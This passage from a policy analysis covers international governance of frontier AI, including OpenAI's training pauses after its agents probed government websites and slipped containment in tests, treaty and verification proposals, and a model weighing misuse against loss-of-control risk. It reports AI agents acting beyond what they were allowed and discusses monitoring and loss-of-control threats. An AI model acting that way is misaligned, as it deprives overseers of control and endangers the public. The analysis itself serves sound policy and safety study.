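In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the newest models that the company meant to deploy. Some of the work resumed after two weeks, but the largest planned run remained on hold.

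OpenAI also said that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards during development, before any release. OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs.

These are serious drawbacks, and OpenAI accepted them while investors were complaining that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that at the time of the earlier failure OpenAI already had tools that could have detected what the agents were trying to do, but hadn't applied them to that test because it had underestimated the system. A legal duty to monitor every such test would not have left that decision to the company.

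The slowdown was brief. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after announcing the pause. At about the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival laboratories (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Later that month, the company paused training of its latest models because its agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

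By early December no joint pause had followed, though OpenAI and Anthropic both still favoured some form of slowdown. One obstacle is legal. Amodei writes that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

Outsiders could not verify much of what OpenAI did in August. Some readers of its announcement asked how anyone could confirm that the new safeguards met the company's requirements. Others suspected marketing, or worried that laboratories would start to cite safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company stopped a run because it was dangerous or because it was failing. OpenAI said it planned to involve outside bodies when it revised its safety framework, which would help if those bodies could see the training itself.

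### Why each government may relax its own rules

Suppose the United States and China both closed these gaps, and each passed a law on internal deployment that would delay its developers by three months. If both enforced their laws, the American lead would stay at roughly eight months. If only the United States did, the lead would shrink to five months, and if only China did, it would grow to eleven.

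Each government therefore has reason to care whether the other enforces its law, but it can't find out through domestic institutions. California's reports go to California, the accord's auditors work for the companies, and Chinese assessments go to Chinese regulators. If officials in Washington suspect that Beijing is ignoring a breach, they may quietly stop enforcing their own law, and officials in Beijing can reason the same way. Both laws might remain on the books, and neither government would be violating an agreement, because no agreement would cover frontier programs.

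Voluntary restraint has the same weakness. Amodei wants to slow down without sacrificing the American lead, and one reason he gives for not pausing is the need to keep authoritarian states from building AI first. A company that shares this view will slow down only as far as it believes it can without its country losing the lead.

Domestic rules are still worth having without a rival government's cooperation, because an accident in California would probably hurt Americans first. The more dangerous officials think the systems are, the more willing they should be to accept a smaller lead over that rival. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good even if the eventual aim is international regulation.

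The EU could provide some of the missing information. Its AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe, so the AI Office could ask American and Chinese laboratories the same questions about containment. But Washington and Beijing would have to trust the office's findings, and it has no authority over their military programs. A developer could also avoid the questions by keeping its most capable system off the European market while still using it at home.

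## Starting with third parties or binding everyone

Neither the United States nor China can check whether the other enforces its own rules on frontier programs, which is a good reason to want an international agreement that covers those programs. Supporters of a third-party regime can reply that nobody is offering such an agreement. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that on September 8, 2026, Bessent said of AI development, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right, an agreement about terrorists may be the only one available, and working together on it might lead the two governments to discuss their own programs later. The obvious precedent is nuclear weapons, where the nuclear powers agreed on strict rules for everyone else while keeping their own arsenals.

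### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and took effect in 1970. It allows the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons but not to pass them on. Every other member promises never to acquire any. Article III also requires these other members to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that uranium and plutonium from civilian reactors don't end up in bombs.

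In return, the non-nuclear countries get help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise in Article VI that all members, including the five, will "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline or numerical targets and doesn't provide for inspectors. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that members must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but it didn't say when.

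The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* describes the five nuclear-weapon states as having an "exemption" that Article VI counters with a legal duty to disarm. As written, the NPT therefore goes further than a regime that binds only third parties. The United States and China made no comparable promise about their own programs in anything they agreed on AI in 2026.

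The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has restrained third parties well. In the 1960s, some people predicted 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years, and today there are nine. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The exempt arsenals grew after the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads that year, and the two superpowers held 99% of them, according to figures by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen reprinted in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986, 80% more than in 1968. By the beginning of 2026, the total had fallen to about 12,187.

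That is less than a third of the 1968 figure. Kristensen and colleagues say that the great majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s, which suggests that the end of the Cold War did more than the treaty, though a defender of the treaty could say that Article VI worked slowly. The number of warheads available for use has been rising since 2017, from 9,272 to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

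### The superpowers' own agreements

The limits that did apply to American and Soviet weapons came from agreements the two countries negotiated with each other.

| Year | Agreement | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Moscow–Washington hotline | Direct messages between the two governments in a crisis |
| 1972 | SALT I | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Limits on defences against missiles |
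| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | A ban on land-based missiles of intermediate range |
| 1991 | START | Cuts in deployed long-range weapons, with inspections |
| 2010 | New START | A cap of 1,550 deployed long-range weapons for each side |

The superpowers agreed to discuss their own nuclear weapons without first spending years cooperating to stop other countries from getting them. The hotline came five years before the NPT. On the day the NPT opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson announced the talks that led to SALT.

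A treaty that limits the wrong thing may achieve little. SALT I froze the number of launchers, so the United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile, and the total number of warheads kept rising. Kristensen and Norris (2013) write in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that arms control agreements had traditionally not required the destruction of warheads and had ignored those in storage.

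These agreements can also end. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) says New START had been in trouble since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding nuclear limits for the first time since the early 1970s. *The End of New START and What's Next?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that month that no negotiations on new limits were under way.

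### Resolution 1540

*Resolution 1540* (2004) is a closer nuclear parallel to Bessent's protocol than the NPT is. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every state, including those that never signed the NPT. States must not help non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws against non-state actors making or acquiring these weapons, and set up domestic controls to stop the weapons from spreading.

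Resolution 1540 doesn't require any government to give up weapons. New START followed six years later, but it replaced the expired START treaty, so the resolution probably did little to bring it about.

A similar resolution on AI would still strengthen a third-party regime. It would reach countries that have no frontier program but might host a reseller of AI accounts or a DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders. The United States and China can't easily close those gaps between themselves.

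### Where the comparison fails for AI

The greatest nuclear danger was always a war between the exempt powers, and the NPT did little to reduce it. The main restraint on the superpowers was fear of retaliation, along with the hotline and the agreements in the table. Fear of retaliation works on people who decide whether to attack, so it does little to prevent an accidental loss of control.

Barring an accident, a warhead also sits in storage until somebody uses it, whereas an AI system can act while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Exempting possession is therefore more dangerous for AI, because running the system can be enough to cause the harm.

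AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. The superpowers took 23 years to get from the NPT to START. AI developers replace their best models every few months, so a similar delay would span many generations of models.

Governments that cooperated could monitor new AI chips more easily than they monitor nuclear equipment, because the chips depend on fewer suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. For many steps in making advanced AI chips, there are only one to three companies.

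The remaining difference is how much leaders fear the technology. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that countries accepted the IAEA's unprecedented inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that governments negotiating limits on AI would feel much the same about the technology. Bessent's remark about a pause suggests that the American government doesn't yet feel that way.

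### Exchanges without a treaty

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that American and Chinese experts share technical practices without negotiating over them. An engineer can explain how to contain a hacking test without either government accepting limits or inspections. Keeping the meetings technical could also avoid repeating the mismatch at the 2024 Geneva talks.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favours "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safeguards for its own reasons. Neither government makes a promise to the other, so there is none to verify. This works best for safeguards that protect a country whatever its rival does, such as better monitoring of internal agents. It works less well for slowing down, because how much a country loses by doing so depends on what its rival does.

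Diplomats also use confidence-building measures, which make each side's behaviour easier for the other to understand. The incident channel is one, and others could include a shared list of what counts as a serious incident or advance notice of a risky test.

These measures are modest, but they can cover the exempt programs from the start, because a company that explains how its containment failed is describing its own system. Their weakness is that an official can attend every meeting and learn exactly how to contain a dangerous model, but a company back home can still ignore the advice.

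### Putting loss of control on the agenda

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the September talks to go further. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter urging the American government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, though it didn't say how the pacing should work.

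The think tank proposed that the United States open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, take questions from the Chinese side and then ask whether China would discuss slowing down. It listed five results to aim for:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns
- a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
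- a joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on misalignment and loss of control

The governments achieved only the first of these, and only in outline, through the incident channel. They did not announce a working group on pacing, a definition of a threat, a declaration on research or a joint statement on loss of control.

The proposal on research might not need an agreement. The Center for American Progress points out that the United States could gain by publishing its methods for controlling AI even if China published nothing, because a safer Chinese model is also safer for Americans. This is the easiest form of parallel action, and its main difficulty is deciding which research on control would also help someone build a more capable model.

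### A draft treaty that halts the frontier

The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

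The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban allows, and OpenAI's older GPT-4 took twenty times as many, by Belfield's figure.

This ceiling would weaken if researchers kept improving their methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run at the limit could achieve what takes 27 times as many operations today. SALT I had the same problem with launchers. To prevent this, the draft also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. The ban would be unusually intrusive, and Scher and colleagues say they don't like it.

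To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones and keep every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At typical efficiency, they would take roughly five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so one hidden cluster of that size couldn't quickly break the ban. It could still run useful experiments, which is another reason for the limits on research. If someone violated the limits, members could respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with other ways of disrupting the project.

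The halt would reduce the risk of misuse too, because frontier programs would stop creating new capabilities for outsiders to copy.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and a repressive government could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers. They think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting these drawbacks. They also concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. More governments might accept that than a pause of several decades.

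A pause by only the United States and China wouldn't be enough. An American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to bring in nearly everyone else through benefits and pressure, but they say the political will for the treaty doesn't exist.

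Finke examines how such a treaty would end, which has been studied less. A government is more likely to join if it can leave, but the treaty achieves little if leaving is too easy. Finke suggests a fixed first period in which a new organisation would work out when development would be safe. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre to date took to build. This would give other members some time to respond before the departing country, or an outsider that had prompted its departure, could build much.

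### An agency and a chip agreement

Belfield would allow frontier training to continue under supervision. Companies would tell their government about a large training run in advance and assess its risks, and they might eventually need regulators' approval. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would monitor whether each country's regulatory system worked. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced chips.

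This gives countries a strong reason to take part, because they can't train frontier models without the chips. It works best on countries that must import them, but the two main sponsors have their own chip industries. Belfield's agreement would therefore put the most pressure on third parties, and its authority over the sponsors would depend on their consent.

It would still be better than the May protocol, because if the sponsors consented, its rules would apply to their frontier programs. Belfield thinks the institutions could take years or decades to build but can start small, with a registry that gives each chip an identity number, followed by random audits.

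Britain has proposed an agreement that would include more countries but is less detailed. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could reach the exempt programs if they covered internal systems, but Britain would have to persuade both the American and Chinese governments to admit the inspectors.

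### What inspectors would have to see

To verify a limit on training, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections could start immediately. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Later, inspectors could check a chip's rough location remotely by having it respond to signals from servers around the world, since responses take longer to arrive from farther away. This remote check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and fakes the responses.

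Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of that work to check the register. Both governments would have to trust the computers that repeated the sample, because it might contain commercial or military secrets.

Another method limits how fast groups of chips can send data to one another. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections within the group but very slow ones to everything outside. They could still answer customers' questions, because sending text requires little data, but they couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run, where chips constantly exchange huge updates. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

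None of this would have revealed the incidents of July 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already trained the models and were testing them. To supervise internal use, inspectors would need to know which systems staff were running, what each could access, whether monitoring was on and what happened after an alert. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring every running copy of a model critical for many purposes, but difficult. Interviews and whistleblower protections could fill some of the gaps.

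Most of the technical methods need years of research before anyone can use them. Governments could partly make up for this by giving inspectors more access, but they have good reasons to refuse. An inspector might learn how a company trains its models or find a way to steal the weights. The data centre might also do classified work. Neither side would fully trust a count of declared chips, because each would suspect the other of hiding some.

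The weaker country has a further objection. The New Arab's *New START treaty expires, removing constraints on Russia and US nuclear arms* (2026) reports that China refuses to negotiate over nuclear weapons because it has only a fraction of the American and Russian totals. China could make the same argument about AI chips if an agreement froze each country's stock, since the United States would keep its advantage. Capping every training run at the same level would instead give the United States a reason to object, because it would lose much of its lead.

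### Whether a first step leads to a second

The argument for starting with third parties assumes that an agreement covering them is achievable and that one covering the sponsors isn't. The 2026 talks only partly support this. Both governments ruled out or avoided limits on development, but the incident channel covers their own models, so they were able to agree on something small about their own programs.

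China may also reject an agreement that exempts American companies. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV argued in a post that if the United States wanted rules, it must first prove they were equally effective against its own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI and the audits required in Illinois. That seems generous, since the audits don't begin until 2028. If Beijing meant what CCTV wrote, an exemption could make even a narrow agreement harder to reach.

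Supporters also expect cooperation on terrorists to build trust. It probably would build some, because officials would learn whom to call and whether the other side's information was reliable. But talks on loss of control may not have to wait for that. Kelly and colleagues returned from Shanghai and Beijing in April convinced that a basis for structured dialogue on the subject already existed. The Center for American Progress argues that the governments need only fear the same danger. It says Chinese leaders worry most that an American company will rush out an uncontrollable model, because nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

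Trust can also be lost. The United States and Russia had decades of experience with inspections and data exchanges when they stopped sharing public figures on their deployed weapons in 2023, three years before New START expired.

The argument also assumes that governments can later use the monitoring they build for outsiders on their own programs. The nuclear record gives little support for this. The IAEA has inspected countries without nuclear weapons for more than half a century, but the five nuclear powers have opened only some civilian sites to it, not their weapons. For START, American and Soviet negotiators created a separate system in which each country inspected the other.

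In AI, whether oversight of third parties could later extend to frontier programs depends on the tool. A registry built to catch chip smugglers could count Google's chips equally well if governments included them. Shared methods for testing dangerous capabilities could also work on an internal model. Customer checks and DNA screening would transfer much less, because they examine buyers. A third-party regime that relied mostly on these would give the two governments almost no practice at inspecting a frontier program.

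Even with trust and working tools, the sponsors would still have to choose to bind themselves. The nuclear powers promised in Article VI to negotiate on disarmament, but the number of warheads rose for almost two decades afterward. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reports that this year's review conference, like those of 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed outcome. The main obstacle this time was a dispute over Iran, but the five nuclear powers also resisted meaningful new steps on disarmament.

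A better example for supporters is the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required countries to cooperate on research and exchange information, but did not require cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone. The Montreal Protocol required cuts two years later, and governments repeatedly tightened them. It helped a great deal that scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985 and that companies were able to develop substitutes for the chemicals, but a substitute for frontier AI is hard to imagine.

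The Vienna Convention was weak, but it didn't exempt the main producers, so governments could strengthen it without first having to extend it to them. The NPT put strict duties on most countries, but its members have never managed to put the nuclear powers under similar inspections. Two cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that a weak agreement covering the frontier programs is a better first step than a strong one that leaves them out. If so, the incident channel and an exchange of containment methods are more likely than the May protocol to lead to limits on the sponsors, though the protocol could do more against terrorists in the meantime.

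### How an exemption could become permanent

Critics fear that a partial agreement would make a wider one less likely. Leaders have limited time for AI, and a signing ceremony could add to false assurance. But the employees' letter and the calls for pacing were persuasive largely because of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and an agreement about terrorists probably wouldn't have stopped them. Refusing the narrow agreement also wouldn't automatically win a government support for the broad one.

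The harm from delay is easier to estimate. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 5,000 chips today will take about 185 in three years. Inspectors who could have watched a few large buildings would then have to find many small ones. Scher and colleagues add that governments may build secret AI facilities as they recognize the technology's value. A first step that takes ten years could therefore make the second much harder to verify, even if both governments wanted it by then.

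The NPT's history also shows how countries can lose their leverage over an exemption. The treaty originally had a term of 25 years, so in 1995 the non-nuclear members could have made its renewal depend on disarmament. Instead, they agreed to extend it indefinitely, partly in return for political commitments on disarmament. After that, they could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

An AI agreement could avoid this by expiring after, say, two years unless the sponsors had accepted inspections of their own programs. That would give other countries leverage. Letting the agreement expire would be risky, though, because the controls on terrorists might lapse with it. The sponsors could reduce that risk by writing those controls into domestic law and letting only the exemption expire.

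## A worked estimate of how much risk remains

A third-party regime could be worth having even if it never leads to a wider agreement. Whether it is depends on how much of the danger comes from outsiders, how many of them the regime stops, and whether it makes the exempt programs race harder. A simple model shows how these factors combine. The numbers in its worked cases are illustrations, not estimates.

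Suppose N hostile people or groups might attempt a catastrophe with AI, and each has a chance p of causing one in a given year. If their attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

misuse risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The same reasoning applies to loss of control. If there are k exempt programs and each has a chance h of a catastrophic loss of control in a year, then:

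loss-of-control risk = 1 − (1 − h)^k

When both risks are small, they are very close to N × p and k × h.

The regime lowers N by keeping dangerous AI away from some attackers. (DNA screening lowers p instead, but halving p has almost the same effect as halving N.) The regime doesn't change k, and it affects h only through the race. A factor g represents that effect by multiplying the loss-of-control risk. This factor is below 1 if leaders with fewer pursuers take more care, and above 1 if secrecy or hostility makes them race harder.

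### A case where the regime halves the risk

If 1,000 hostile actors each have a 0.001% chance of success a year, the annual misuse risk is about 1.0%. A regime that keeps AI from 800 of them cuts that risk to about 0.2%.

If six exempt programs each have a 0.1% chance of losing control in a year, their combined risk is about 0.6% a year (1.0% with ten programs). If g is 1, the regime lowers the total risk from about 1.6% to 0.8%. Even a regime that stopped every outsider would leave the 0.6% from exempt programs.

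The regime would do net harm only if it added more to the loss-of-control risk than the 0.8 percentage points it removes from misuse risk, which would require g to exceed about 2.3. If the regime made the race worse by half (g = 1.5), the total risk would still fall to 1.1%.

It is hard to say whether 2.3 is a lot. In one version of the racing model described earlier, doubling the enmity between two rivals raised the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%, a factor of 1.6. In another version, the same doubling raised it from 0% to 50%.

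### When one danger is much larger

The result changes if one threat is far bigger than the other. This table repeats the calculation with h ten times higher, then with p ten times higher instead. In every case the regime cuts N from 1,000 to 200, and the totals with the regime assume g is 1.

| Case | Misuse risk, without and with the regime | Loss-of-control risk | Total, without and with the regime | Net harm if g exceeds |
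|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case (p = 0.001%, h = 0.1%) | 1.0%, 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6%, 0.8% | 2.3 |
| Loss of control dominant (h = 1%) | 1.0%, 0.2% | 5.9% | 6.8%, 6.0% | 1.13 |
| Misuse dominant (p = 0.01%) | 9.5%, 2.0% | 0.6% | 10.1%, 2.6% | 14 |

When most of the risk comes from misuse, the regime removes about three quarters of the risk, and it is very hard to imagine its effect on racing being bad enough to cancel that gain.

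When loss of control dominates, the regime removes only about an eighth of the total risk, but in percentage points that is nearly as much as in the first case. Someone who fears loss of control most therefore has almost as much reason as anyone else to want terrorists kept away from AI. But if the regime had the side effect of intensifying the race by just 13%, it would do more harm than good, and nobody can estimate g anywhere near that precisely.

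### When spreading capabilities restore N

These cases assume the regime keeps N low. Open models have recently caught up with private ones in about four to seven months, so suppose the regime holds N at 200 for six months, after which all 1,000 actors have the capability.

If the regime works for only six months, the misuse risk in the first year is 0.6%, compared with 0.2% under a lasting regime and 1.0% without one. From the second year on, the regime no longer reduces misuse risk. With the first case's numbers, the total risk over five years is 7.7% without a regime, 3.9% with a lasting one, and 7.3% with one that works for six months. If the race stays sharper for all five years, the threshold for net harm falls from 2.3 to about 1.13.

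This estimate is too pessimistic in one way, because it follows a single capability. Exempt programs keep creating new capabilities, and the regime would delay each one. If the newest models always accounted for most of the misuse risk, a series of short delays could work almost as well as a lasting regime.

The estimate also leaves out how defenders use a delay. Even a short one helps much more if they spend it preparing, as in the earlier hospital example.

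### Surveys that separate the causes

Few surveys cover misuse and loss of control separately. In the largest recent one, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They rated only the risks they knew about, so at most 84 of them judged weapons and cyberattacks and at most 125 judged misaligned AI.

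If companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average estimate was 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and about 17% for misalignment, a gap well within the survey's margin of error. With practical and cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 12% and 9%, so the experts thought precautions would reduce both risks by a similar amount.

If the two risks were independent, 21% and 17% would combine to about 34% over five years. Cutting the weapons risk, the 21%, by four fifths would lower the total to about 21%. But the weapons category covers governments' own weapons programs as well as lone attackers. If half of the weapons risk came from governments that the regime exempts, the same cut to the other half would lower the total only to about 28%. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated, so any combined figure is rough.

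The older *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from 2021, suggests the opposite. It asked 75 researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or leaves it permanently far short of its potential) and to estimate how likely different scenarios were to have been the cause. The median researcher gave a combined 50% to three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control, but the median for each of the five named scenarios, including misuse, was 10% to 12.5%. Answers varied widely, and every scenario received 70% or more from at least one researcher.

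Part of the difference between the two surveys probably comes from how bad the outcome has to be to count. A terrorist could kill a million people without coming close to ending humanity. Forecasts from a 2022 tournament, which Hadshar summarised with the Forecasting Research Institute, fit this explanation. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, and the chance that an engineered pathogen would do so at 0.8%. They put the chance of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.01% from an engineered pathogen. They therefore rated AI less than three times as likely as a pathogen to cause the smaller disaster, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction.

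The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar division in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% from unaligned AI and 3.3% from engineered pathogens, out of a total of about one in six. Pathogens are only a loose stand-in for misuse of AI, because people could make them without AI. Unlike Ord's, the tournament's AI figures also include catastrophes that AI causes for reasons other than misalignment.

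### Estimates for a single threat or for the total

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he thought the chance was "greater than 10 percent within the next decade," as Fortune (2026) reported. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, so his estimate seems to be mainly about loss of control. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he said the danger doesn't come from present models.

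A 10% risk over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year, nearly twice the 0.6% in the first case. The risk he has in mind would presumably come later in the decade.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) reached a much lower figure by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. It estimated about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070, or roughly 0.1% a year. It explicitly excluded cases where AI empowers the wrong people. With lower and higher guesses for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

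The 0.6% in the first case therefore lies between Carlsmith's figure and Hubinger's. That case's 1.0% for misuse is close to the 1.2 percentage points a year that biosecurity experts thought more capable AI would add to the risk of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. These comparisons make the case a reasonable starting point but no more, because the estimates describe very different disasters.

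The most recent large forecast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, doesn't estimate the risk from each threat separately. It surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progressed slowly. For the years up to 2030, the figures were 1% and 0.08%.

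### Why the numbers disagree

Estimates of existential risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% on nearly the same question among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject.

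Neither discussion nor expertise necessarily resolves disagreement about the size of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 150 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Superforecasters have done well on political and economic questions a year or two ahead, but nobody can yet check their accuracy on forecasts for 2100.

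People also define the risk differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that insiders use "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, in several senses. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two people who agree completely about the future could give very different numbers.

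Forecasters' estimates also depend heavily on how fast they expect AI to improve. In the 2026 forecasts, a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Someone who gave a low number in 2022 may have doubted that AI would improve quickly, rather than that it would be dangerous.

### Why few estimates separate the two threats

Most estimates of total risk combine the two threats. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls "doom" a catch-all that ranges from bad actors with powerful AI to systems that escape human control. Dario Amodei's widely quoted 10% to 25%, for example, includes "intentional misuse," according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Such a total can't show what a third-party regime would achieve, because a 10% risk entirely from terrorism would require the opposite policy from a 10% risk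 entirely from misalignment.

Habit explains some of this. The 2023 survey of AI researchers reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used three versions of its extinction question. One was limited to "human inability to control" advanced AI, but none was limited to misuse.

The threats are also hard to separate, because a terrorist and a misaligned system can use the same ability. The highest figure in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, 21.5%, was for "dangerous capabilities," a category that deliberately covers both. Dividing the categories further would have required asking many more questions of experts who already had to rate each risk in several ways.

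*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) does ask for a cause, but it queried 241 language models rather than people. The median estimate of the risk was 10%. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause was loss of control, and it was almost never malicious use. This is poor evidence about the size of either threat because, as Kauk says, the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls.

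### What the model leaves out

The model has no term for misuse by the powerful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives the example of a government using an aligned AI to wage an unusually destructive war. If the risk of such misuse by the sponsors and their developers were 0.5% a year, the total in the first case would fall from 2.1% to 1.3%, a cut of less than two fifths instead of half.

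It also assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, although they would all be using similar models. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this year's AI makes a devastating attack fairly easy, giving each attacker a 1% chance of success, and that otherwise nobody can succeed. Each attacker's overall chance of success is still 0.001%, as in the first case. But if AI does make the attack easy, at least one of 1,000 attackers will almost certainly succeed, and at least one of 200 probably will. Cutting N from 1,000 to 200 therefore lowers the misuse risk only from 0.10% to 0.09%. As Bostrom argued, reducing the number of attackers helps little once an attack is easy.

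The exempt programs aren't independent either. If all six shared the same flaw and failed together, their combined risk would be 0.1% rather than 0.6%. Each of the two threats can also make the other more likely. A thief could lose control of a stolen model, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a catastrophe could speed up people's loss of power to AI. To that extent, stopping terrorists would also lower the risk of losing control.

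Severity makes the largest difference. The model counts every catastrophe equally, whether it kills a million people or everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the two stages by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it then leads to an existential outcome. (It adds a separate term for existential outcomes that arrive gradually, with no catastrophe first.)

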